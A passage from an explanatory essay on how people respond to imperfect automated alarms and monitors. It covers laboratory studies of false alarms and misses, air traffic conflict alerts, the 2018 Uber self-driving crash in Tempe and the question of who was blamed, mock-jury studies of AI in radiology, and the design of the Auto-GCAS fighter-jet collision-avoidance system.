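False alarms hurt performance more than he predicted. The students still answered 93 percent of the true alerts, but took four times as long as the perfect-aid group, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They also kept the ball on target less well than that group before any alert had sounded. Dixon and colleagues infer from the poorer tracking that the students were checking the gauge even while the aid was silent, though they had no reason to, since this aid never missed a failure.

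The students with the false-alarm-prone aid were also significantly worse at detecting failures than students with no aid. The difference between the miss-prone aid and no aid was not statistically significant.

An earlier experiment, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), recorded where 39 student pilots looked while they flew a simulated drone, searched for targets on the ground and monitored the aircraft's gauges. With no automated aid, they spent 13 percent of their time looking at the gauges during quiet periods. A perfect aid cut this to 6 percent, but an aid prone to false alarms cut it only to 11 percent, and one prone to misses raised it to 19 percent.

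When an alert sounded while the pilots were busy inspecting a target, those with the perfect aid looked at the gauges after 4.5 seconds and those with the miss-prone aid after 4.0. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid took 16 seconds to look, then spent about 7.5 seconds longer checking the reading before they responded. They caught only 42 percent of failures during these busy periods, compared with 92 percent for pilots with no aid. Each pilot faced only ten failures, so the percentages are rough, but the delays show the same loss of compliance that Dixon and colleagues found later.

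### Why false alarms might weaken reliance

Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are easier to notice than misses, because someone who checks a false alarm discovers the error immediately, while a miss may go unnoticed for some time or never be noticed. People who notice false alarms may conclude that the aid is bad in general and stop trusting its silence as well as its alarms.

Wiczorek and colleagues made misses and false alarms equally visible. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred pictures. Before each picture, either a red cue told them to expect the digit or a green cue told them not to, and after each answer they learned whether they had been right. In two of the groups, green cues were right 90 percent of the time. Students in these groups relied on green when red cues were right 95 percent of the time, but gave it no weight when red cues were right only 75 percent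 of the time. Raising the accuracy of green from 75 to 95 percent, however, made no difference to how students responded to red. Visibility alone therefore can't explain the asymmetry. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may be more afraid of causing a miss than a false alarm, so any doubt about the aid makes them more careful when it reports no danger.

Other results fit Meyer's original prediction better. When Wickens and Colcombe lowered the threshold of their traffic alert, student pilots complied with it less but steered better. The lower threshold also cut misses from ten to four, which gave pilots good reason to trust the alert's silence more. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, the false alarms did not come with fewer misses, because the perfect aid used for comparison had no misses either. False alarms were also more common there, at 44 percent of alerts compared with 28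 percent at Wickens and Colcombe's lower threshold.

Dixon and colleagues' design better isolates how false alarms affect people, but Wickens and Colcombe's is closer to the choice a designer faces, since moving a threshold always changes the rates of both false alarms and misses. Together, the studies suggest that extra false alarms can be worthwhile if accepting them really reduces misses, and that they do harm on both counts if it doesn't.

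### Answering some alarms and ignoring others

Many people who distrust an alarm still answer it some of the time. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were true. About 90 percent of the students matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, so they answered roughly three in four alarms when three in four were true. The rest answered either all the alarms or none.

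Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms lowers accuracy when nothing distinguishes a true alarm from a false one. If 75 percent of alarms are true, someone who answers all of them is right 75 percent of the time, while someone who answers a random 75 percent is right only 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5 percent of the time. However serious each kind of error is, answering at random can never beat the better of answering every alarm or answering none.

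People who can check an alarm have a third option besides obeying or ignoring it. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments on 256 students in a simulated chemical plant, where an alarm flagged containers of faulty product. The detector always had a sensitivity of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 40 percent. The researchers varied only the base rate of faulty containers, from about 5 to about 82 percent, which moved the alarm's precision from 10 to 90 percent.

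In the first experiment, the students could not check whether an alarm was true. By the second half, those whose alarms were true 10 percent of the time answered only 16 percent of them, while those whose alarms were true 70 or 90 percent of the time answered nearly all. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored at least 90 percent of them, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all.

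In the second experiment, students could inspect a container before deciding, which took them away from their other task for about eight seconds. The cry-wolf effect, in which people ignore an alarm because it has often been false, almost disappeared. Even when nine in ten alarms were false, no student ignored 90 percent of them, and most students checked nearly every one.

The students with the least precise alarms made the right decision on 98 percent of them. Those whose alarms had a precision of 70 percent made the right decision on only 82 percent, because they answered many alarms without checking them. Checking took time from their other job, ordering chemicals. Students whose alarms were right half the time or less completed about 61 orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

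The students also treated two equal risks differently. When 90 percent of alarms were correct, they often responded without checking and accepted a 10 percent chance that the response was needless. When only 10 percent were correct, they would not accept a 10 percent chance of a miss, although both errors lost them the same number of points. This fits Wiczorek and colleagues' suggestion that people fear misses more than needless responses.

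Making the check almost twice as long had little effect in the third experiment. Adding another task in the fourth had a larger effect, as students whose alarms had 10 percent precision went back to ignoring most of them, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90 percent. A monitor's false alarms are therefore most likely to make people ignore it when they can't check its alerts or don't have time to.

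The alarms in these experiments were also far more reliable than many real ones. The least accurate alarm that Manzey and colleagues tested was right one time in ten, while in the second Philadelphia hospital study only about one alarm in 235 called for action. Students who are willing to check ten alarms to find a true one might not be willing to check 235.

### How reliable an aid must be to help

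If a bad aid is worse than none, there should be a level of reliability at which an aid starts to help. In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon published an informal synthesis of experiments that compared people working with an imperfect aid and people working alone. They estimated that an aid starts to help when it classifies about 70 percent of events correctly.

Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis more formally for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), using 12 studies. They estimated the cutoff at 65 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 39 to 72 percent. The data are therefore compatible with a cutoff well below 50 percent or slightly above Wickens and Dixon's figure. They found no statistically reliable link between how much an aid helped and its precision, sensitivity or false positive rate.

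The percentage of events classified correctly is also a poor guide outside the laboratory, because it includes every harmless event on which the monitor stays silent. This matters little when half of the trials are failures, as in Dixon and colleagues' experiment. But the monitor in the worked example would pass easily on this measure, even though most of its alerts were false.

Rein and colleagues found that Conflict Probe, a program that predicts up to 20 minutes ahead whether two aircraft will come too close, could pass or fail their evaluation depending on how many obviously safe pairs of aircraft they counted. It scored above the confidence interval when they counted all the pairs it had correctly ignored, and below it when they counted none. The program's predictions appeared only on a secondary display, and the FAA was considering whether to show them on the main radar screen as well.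 Controllers generally thought it gave too many false or unnecessary alerts.

So an organization can't use the 70 percent rule to judge whether a real monitor is good enough, even for giving advice, until it has decided which correct silences are useful to the person at the screen. Silence about two aircraft that are far apart, for example, isn't useful, because the person doesn't need a computer to know they are safe.

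### Air traffic controllers who did not stop listening

Controllers also have an older and more urgent warning, Conflict Alert, which makes the labels of two aircraft flash when it predicts they will come too close within about two or three minutes. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks around 495 of these alerts and judged 45 percent to be false, with rates ranging from 28 to 58 percent. If false alarms alone caused people to ignore alerts, rates this high should have led controllers to ignore Conflict Alert.

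Controllers at centers with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that responses were slower at those centers. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), a conference paper with slightly different totals from five facilities, also found that aircraft came too close no more often where false alerts were more common.

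One reason is that controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. Watching the traffic is their main job, and their radar screen shows much of the information the alert uses, so a controller who sees a flashing label may already know about the conflict and have dealt with it. Dixon and colleagues' students, by contrast, had to interrupt one task to do a calculation about another. The controllers were more like Manzey and colleagues' students who could check their alarms, except that the controllers had usually been checking all along.

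When a conflict between two aircraft was hard to visualize, controllers depended more on the system to warn them but complied less with its warnings. This is worrying because an alert is most useful for a danger that the person would otherwise overlook. Wickens and colleagues recommended improving the system for these conflicts but saw no need for other substantial changes to its algorithm.

Unanswered alerts are common in air traffic control and are weak evidence of fatigue. The FAA report *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) found that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts examined, many of which were very brief. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) used the length of alerts and the timing of controllers' responses to estimate how many were unnecessary.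 For aircraft cruising between airports, the estimates were 62 percent of conflict alerts and 91 percent of low-altitude warnings. Near airports, they were 44 and 61 percent. An alert can be unnecessary without being false, for example if the controller has already solved the problem.

The study of 495 alerts compared only a few centers, and the researchers could not assign false alarm rates to them as they would in a laboratory. The rates it covered were also lower than some elsewhere. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) covers 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in West African airspace. Expert reviewers judged 313 of them to be false. The paper says controllers there anticipate conflicts with other tools, such as one that checks flight plans against each other. With fewer than 1 percent of the alerts correct, controllers would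 learn very little from them anyway.

The American controllers' good record does not justify letting Conflict Alert steer aircraft, because nearly half of its interventions would respond to false alerts, and many of the rest would duplicate or interfere with a course change the controller had already made. As with the sepsis model at the University of Michigan, automatic action could help only when an alert was true and people had not yet acted on it.

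### From advice to action

Most alarm experiments, including all of those above, measure how people respond to alerts, not whether they would let the machine respond for them. None of the students could hand the response key to the aid. High compliance doesn't show that they would have, because someone who answers 93 percent of true alerts after checking the gauge may not want the aid to act unchecked. In a workplace, a manager or regulator who never hears the alarm often decides whether the machine can act on its own.

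The experiments give some idea of how the aids would have performed alone. The perfect aid would have been right on every trial. Judging by Dixon and colleagues' agreement rates, students using it were right on about 95 percent, because they occasionally disagreed with it. Each faulty aid would have been right on 60 percent of trials alone. Students raised this to about 82 percent with the aid prone to false alarms and 89 percent with the one prone to misses.

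In Wiczorek and colleagues' picture task, students who had both the picture and a cue did worse than the cue alone. The less accurate cues had a d' of 1.93 and the more accurate ones 3.03, but students using them reached at most 1.64 and 2.39. They would have done better by always following the cue, because the pictures were so blurred that their own judgment was much less accurate. By contrast, Dixon and colleagues' students could read the gauge more accurately than the faulty aids. Whether a human check improves on a monitor depends heavily on whether the person can detect something the monitor misses.

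Based on their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues recommend automating the response when nobody can check an alarm and its precision is above 50 percent, since people would answer nearly every alarm anyway. The 50 percent threshold comes from their scoring, which penalized a miss and a needless response equally, so that C equals H in the threshold rule. The threshold would be far lower for a table saw's brake and higher for Michigan's fraud findings.

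Below 50 percent, where misses are very costly, Manzey and colleagues advise requiring operators to respond to every alarm. An operator who must obey every alarm and cannot check any delays the response without adding judgment. The organization can still say that a person took the action, which may matter to a manager who fears blame for what a machine does.

Research on the degree of automation comes closer to comparing advice with action. A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. More automation meant that the machine took over later stages of the task or did more within a stage. As long as the machine worked, performance generally improved with more automation (average rank correlation 0.51). When the machine broke down and people had to take over, those who had used more automation generally did worse (average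 correlation −0.34).

The trade-off was steeper in the six experiments where automation went from analyzing information to choosing or carrying out an action. The correlations there were 0.68 while the machine worked and −0.90 after it failed. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who still choose the actions keep a better grasp of the situation. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares the pattern to felling trees, where taller trees fall harder.

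Letting a monitor act on every alert may make an organization's staff less able to cope when the monitor breaks down. The threshold rule leaves out this drawback because it covers only a single alert. If people have to step in often, the drawback could outweigh the benefit of faster intervention. It matters much less for a table saw, whose blade no user could stop in time anyway.

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) compared partial and full automation in an experiment on pilots. Under partial automation, a computer located and identified targets, and the pilot decided whether to release a weapon. Pilots responded faster on a separate monitoring task in this condition than under full automation. The paper concludes from the pilots' measured performance that they should keep control of the weapon. The experiment did not test whether they would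 have agreed to give up that control.

More recent work on cars has also concentrated on performance and attention. In their meta-analysis *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe earlier findings as mixed. Partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload in some studies and a workload similar to manual driving in others. Some studies also found that drivers looked away from the road much more once the system was on. These results help show whether drivers can supervise a car that acts, but not whether they will accept one, since drivers may accept a system that makes supervision worse or reject one that improves it.

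Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to a critic, doubt that experiments on levels of automation can predict performance in complex workplaces at all. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so designers should derive principles from observing real work instead. The air traffic alerts give some support to this view, since false alarms that would have slowed students at a screen had no visible effect on controllers' responses to real conflicts. But Manzey and colleagues' second experiment gave a similar result once the students, like controllers, could see the evidence behind the alarm.

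## Uber's test car in Tempe: braking withheld, and who was blamed

The test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of March 18, 2018, could steer, accelerate and brake by itself, whereas an air traffic Conflict Alert can only warn a controller. Uber, which was developing the car's automated driving system, had restricted the system's authority to brake hard in an emergency and left that job to the person in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez. She was looking down until about one second before the car hit Herzberg.

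The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### The last six seconds

The car, a modified Volvo XC90, scanned the road with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then predicted its path from its class and earlier positions. For example, the software predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would probably continue along it, but treated an "other" object as standing still.

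Whenever the software changed an object's class, it discarded the earlier positions and started again. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, as Herzberg was doing.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classified as | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle | not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | standing still |
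| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | standing still or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | in the car's path; emergency, but car holds back from braking |
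| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle | in the car's path; chime sounds and car plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Vasquez turns the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time. She was walking across the road the whole time, but the software kept losing the record of her movement, so it never correctly predicted her path. By the time it recognized an emergency, 4.4 of the 5.6 seconds between first detection and impact had passed. The car slowed slightly in the last two seconds only because its route included a right turn at the next intersection.

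Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and to allow for people crossing anywhere. When the company simulated the crash with a September 2018 version, the software identified a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber was testing its own fix, but the result suggests that the car could have avoided the crash with ordinary braking if its software had correctly identified what it was detecting.

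### Why the car held back

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require a deceleration of more than 7 meters per second squared, or about 71 percent of the pull of gravity. Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 meters per second cubed.

In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second, during which it could check whether the hazard was real and look for another path, or the operator could take over. If the hazard was still there afterward, the car braked up to its limits, but only if that would prevent a collision. If braking could not prevent the collision, the car sounded a chime and slowed gradually instead of braking hard to make the impact less severe.

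Uber told the NTSB that it had added the one-second delay because it was worried that false alarms might cause the car to make needless, extreme maneuvers.

This was a reasonable worry. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. The NTSB did not attribute those collisions to needless braking, but they show how a sudden stop in traffic could cause a crash. None of the 37 involved hitting a pedestrian. Because real emergencies were so rare, even a fairly good detector would raise mostly false alarms.

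Whether the delay was justified depends on how often the software wrongly detected an emergency, which the NTSB's report does not include. The harm was a death, so by the C/(C + H) rule, hard braking could be worthwhile even if most of the alarms were false. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might make technical sense in a system still under development, but objected to combining it with withholding hard braking when a crash was unavoidable.

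The braking limits probably mattered more than the delay. At 43 mph, a car braking at Uber's maximum needs about 87 feet to stop, and Herzberg was about 73 feet away when the software recognized the emergency. The brakes would also have taken up to 1.4 seconds to reach that maximum, by which time the car would have hit her. A rough calculation from these limits suggests that without the delay, the car would have hit her at between 30 and 35 mph instead of 39. Police measurements showed that the car could decelerate at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 68 feet, plus the distance it covered while the brakes took hold.

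After the crash, Uber gradually shortened the delay and then removed it. It also let the car build up braking four times as fast and brake hard to soften an impact. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash, and with better software for predicting where people would go. The result therefore doesn't show that the old car could have braked freely at 45 mph without causing trouble.

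### The brakes Volvo had already installed

The XC90 came from the factory with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving.

News reports after the crash linked the disabling of Volvo's braking to the fear of false alarms. Fortune (2018), covering the NTSB's preliminary findings, reported that Uber had disabled it to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior." The NTSB's final report instead says that the Uber and Volvo radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and that the car's brakes had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them. Concern about false alarms explains the limits on Uber's own system, but apparently not the decision to turn off Volvo's.

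Volvo simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before. In 17 of the 20 variations, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in a good result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

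When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash, it kept Volvo's system on. Engineers had resolved the conflict between the two systems by moving Uber's radars to another frequency and working out which system should have priority. Before that fix, the test car had less protection against hitting a pedestrian than the same model from a dealer.

### Relying on an attentive operator

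With both kinds of automatic braking restricted or off, Uber relied on the operator to notice an emergency and take over. It required operators to keep their hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal. But the car did not alert the operator when the one-second delay began, and the chime sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact.

An earlier chime would probably not have saved Herzberg. Vasquez looked up about one second before impact, and the NTSB concluded that she could no longer avoid the collision by then. A chime at the start of the delay would have sounded only about 0.2 seconds before she looked up. To prevent the crash, the operator had to be watching the road already and react to Herzberg before the software recognized the danger. Uber therefore relied most on human attention in the situations its software handled worst.

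The NTSB reviewed research on automation complacency, which means paying too little attention to a machine because it usually works, and concluded that "humans are very poor" at this kind of watching. The research also shows that people are worse at detecting failures when they are rare. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself, and Uber's fleet had completed it about 50,000 times.

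On the night of the crash, Vasquez was looking down toward the bottom of the center console, where she had put her phone, for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. In the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Her video-streaming account was playing a television show throughout the trip.

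Uber had evidence that its operators' attention could lapse. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it used cameras facing the driver's seat to catch 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. It fired nine and retrained the other nine. But supervisors rarely looked at the recordings unless someone had reported a problem, and the NTSB found no sign that anybody had ever reviewed Vasquez's.

Uber had also removed the second operator from the car about five months before the crash. Until then, the driver had watched the road while the second operator noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. General Motors' self-driving company, Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019). A second person might have seen Herzberg, and would have made it harder for the driver to watch a show.

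After the crash, Uber went back to two operators and installed a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds and reports it to a supervisor. The old cameras had only made recordings that somebody might look at later.

### Who was blamed

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also managed safety, despite having no experience in doing so.

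The NTSB also found that Herzberg's decision to cross there contributed to the crash, and that drugs had probably impaired her judgment. It criticized Arizona's transportation department for overseeing the tests too loosely. The state did not require companies to apply before testing a car with a person inside.

The NTSB investigates causes and does not decide who is legally liable. Sheila Polk, the Yavapai County Attorney, had to decide about criminal charges. Her office took the case because prosecutors in Maricopa County, where the crash happened, had previously worked with Uber. Polk (2019) announced her decision on Uber in a letter of March 4, more than eight months before the NTSB adopted its final report. She found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but gave no reasons, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) noted. She recommended that the police investigate Vasquez further.

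Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carried a minimum of a year in prison. In July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports. The plea agreement would reduce the offense to a misdemeanor if she completed probation, according to the television station KTNV.

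Fortune (2019) reports that Uber settled with Herzberg's family and ended its testing in Arizona, where the governor had already suspended its permission. But only Vasquez faced a criminal charge.

### Was the operator a moral crumple zone?

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes a position roughly like this one, in which responsibility for an action can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system's behavior. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a person acting as a moral crumple zone takes the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) applies the idea to airline pilots, who are legally responsible for a plane even while software is flying it.

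Much of the Tempe case fits this pattern. Vasquez did not choose the braking limits, turn off Volvo's system or remove the second operator. The car did not alert her that it had detected an object or was withholding braking. Uber designed her job so that any collision the software failed to prevent would also be her failure.

Vasquez could have taken control at any time by touching the brake or turning the wheel, which would have switched off the automated system immediately. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. Vasquez told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere," but four nights later, an officer driving the same car slowly toward the spot could see a stand-in from 637 feet away.

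Her lawyers disputed part of this account. They told the court that while the show was playing, she was looking at a messaging app used by Uber employees, according to Fox News (2023). If so, she was distracted from the road by work rather than by the show.

Automation predictably makes people complacent, but that may not excuse their complacency. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, an article on the ethics of relying on machines, treats it as plausibly negligent to follow an automated system's cues, or its silence, without looking at readily available evidence. Vasquez's conduct is a fairly clear example, since she could have seen the evidence through her windshield.

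So Elish's term describes the outcome of the criminal case better than Vasquez's role in the crash. She deserved some of the blame, and the NTSB's findings suggest that Uber deserved a good deal too, but prosecutors charged only her. The term would better fit an operator who watched the road, trusted the car to brake, and then faced the same charge because the chime came too late.

### Does accountability make people more careful?

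Holding operators responsible might still be worthwhile if it made them pay more attention. Psychologists have tested whether it does in studies of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking other information. This bias leads to errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the aid did not report it, and errors of commission, when they follow the aid even though it is wrong.

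Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found in *Accountability and automation bias* that people made fewer of these errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues had already reported a benefit from accountability in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996).

They had less success with professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and making the pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But the researchers noticed this only afterward, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots are also already accountable for their flying at work, so an experimenter may not be able to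 make them feel much more so.

In an Arizona State University thesis, Wilkins cites the 2000 experiment as evidence that accountability improves performance, but notes that little research covers people working with automation. The existing research gives limited support for relying on blame to keep an operator alert. Uber's operators already knew they could lose their jobs for using a phone. But that threat depended on recordings that supervisors rarely watched, whereas participants in an experiment can expect someone to look at their results.

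### How jurors judge an ignored alert

A jury may find it harder to forgive someone who dismissed an alert than an operator who looked away and missed a danger that no alarm had pointed out. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested this with more than 1,300 members of the public, who each read about a radiologist being sued for missing either bleeding in the brain or lung cancer. Participants then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and a "no" counted as siding with the patient.

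The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about an AI system that had examined the same image. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided against the radiologist in each condition:

| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
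| AI missed it too, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain bleed case, the share of people siding with the patient was almost 17 percentage points higher when the radiologist had rejected a correct AI alert than when no AI was used. When the AI also missed the bleed, the share did not differ significantly from the share with no AI. Bernstein said in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that people tend to think of AI as magic that gets everything right.

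When participants learned that half of the AI's positive results were wrong, the share siding against the radiologist fell from 72.9 to 48.8 percent in one case, but only from 78.7 to 73.1 percent in the lung cancer case. With about 136 people in each condition, the smaller drop could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that participants may have seen one illness and its outcome as more severe than the other.

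The radiologist's workflow also affects blame. In a follow-up with 282 participants, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the AI again correctly flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist again missed it. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7 percent of participants sided with the patient. That fell to 52.9 percent when the radiologist had looked both before and after seeing the result. The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in both cases, so participants seem to have given credit for the extra effort. The second reading takes time, though, and nobody knows whether it would also reduce liability when the AI misses something (AJMC, 2026).

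These were short written cases with a single question at the end. Real jurors hear from expert witnesses and argue with each other, so the percentages predict verdicts poorly. The comparison between conditions is more useful, because participants were randomly assigned to the versions they read.

### What the incentive is, and where it stops

If Uber's car had braked hard for a shadow and a truck had hit it from behind, the car's records would have shown that the software caused the stop, and investigators could have identified whoever had allowed it to brake. When the car failed to brake for Herzberg, it was following its design, and a person sat in the driver's seat whose job was to brake. A manager who mainly wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason not to let a monitor act on its own, even if it would prevent more harm than it caused. The outcome of the criminal case would not discourage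 this reasoning, but the NTSB did not find that anyone at Uber followed it, and the company's stated worry about needless braking is enough to explain its decision.

The protection is weaker if the monitor records an alert that somebody ignored. Some hospitals permanently store an AI system's findings with the patient's images, according to the 2026 article *Radiologist burnout*, so a patient's lawyer could show a jury what the AI had marked. Even without AI, jurors struggle to excuse a missed abnormality once someone has pointed it out to them, according to the radiologist Leonard Berlin, whom *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes.

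Such records also give the person reviewing alerts a reason to accept them. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes an experiment with 2,000 US adults, which suggested that doctors who accept an AI's advice, even for unusual treatment, are probably safer from lawsuits than many people assume. Grayson Baird, who worked on both mock-jury studies, said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that the serious consequences of wrongly disagreeing with AI discourage radiologists from disagreeing at all. Patients then undergo extra scans and tests, which everyone pays for.

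Radiologists are easily swayed by AI in any case. In the pilot study *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, they missed 2.7 percent of abnormalities on chest X-rays without AI, but between 20.7 and 33.0 percent when an AI wrongly reported no abnormality. When it wrongly reported an abnormality, their false positives rose from 51.4 percent to more than 80 percent. A reviewer who fears a lawsuit and tends to trust the machine will approve many of its mistakes. The organization then gets much the same false interventions as it would from an automatic system, but later and after using the reviewer's time.

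Judging by the brain bleed case, recording a monitor's error rate helps protect people who disagree with it for good reason. It would probably not protect someone who ignored a monitor that was nearly always right. Bernstein and colleagues did not test such a monitor, but jurors who learned that 95 percent of its alerts were correct would presumably want a very good explanation for ignoring one.

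## Two aircraft systems that take the controls

Uber limited its car's emergency braking because it worried about needless, extreme maneuvers. Engineers had a similar worry when they built the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, which flies a fighter jet away from the ground when the pilot fails to. To address this, they measured how late the system would have to act for pilots not to mind.

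Boeing's 737 MAX airliner also had software, called MCAS, that could move the controls without the pilots' approval. A single faulty sensor could set it off, and this happened on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

### How Auto-GCAS works

Auto-GCAS guards against controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot unintentionally flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may be disoriented in cloud, busy with another task, or unconscious after a hard turn drains blood from the brain. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) attributes about half of all F-16 losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to ground collisions. According to The Aviationist's *Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System Certified on USMC F/A-18s* (2025), a pilot who passes out is incapacitated for 12 seconds on average and needs another 15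 to recover. A jet at 600 mph travels four and a half miles in those 27 seconds.

Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe the system's steps. It:

1. locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain;
2. projects the aircraft's path over the map;
3. builds a profile of the ground ahead, based on the aircraft's position and current maneuver;
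4. compares the path with the profile;
5. if a collision is imminent, performs a recovery at the last moment and then returns control to the pilot.

During the recovery, the aircraft rolls abruptly upright and then pulls up at about 5 g, so the pilot feels about five times their normal weight. The recovery begins when the predicted path touches the terrain profile, according to the Air Force Reserve Command, and continues until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

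The designers followed three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede, and avoid collision. Avoiding collision ranks last even though it is the system's purpose. If Auto-GCAS can't verify the data from its orientation sensors, it does nothing, because a recovery based on wrong data could fly the aircraft into the ground. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which explains the rules for an open-source version, also says that the system must not impede pilots because they will turn it off if it keeps interrupting them.

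*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists more detailed requirements. Auto-GCAS must not act when the aircraft is landing, refueling in the air, or flying too slowly, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. It must notify the pilot when a recovery starts and ends, and record data about each one. The pilot must be able to interrupt a recovery, start one manually, or turn the system off.

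These rules allow some misses in exchange for fewer false interventions. Makers of hospital monitors tend to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer real problems, but those false alarms only make a noise. A false alarm from Auto-GCAS takes control of the aircraft from its pilot, possibly during combat.

### Thirty years from test aircraft to fleet

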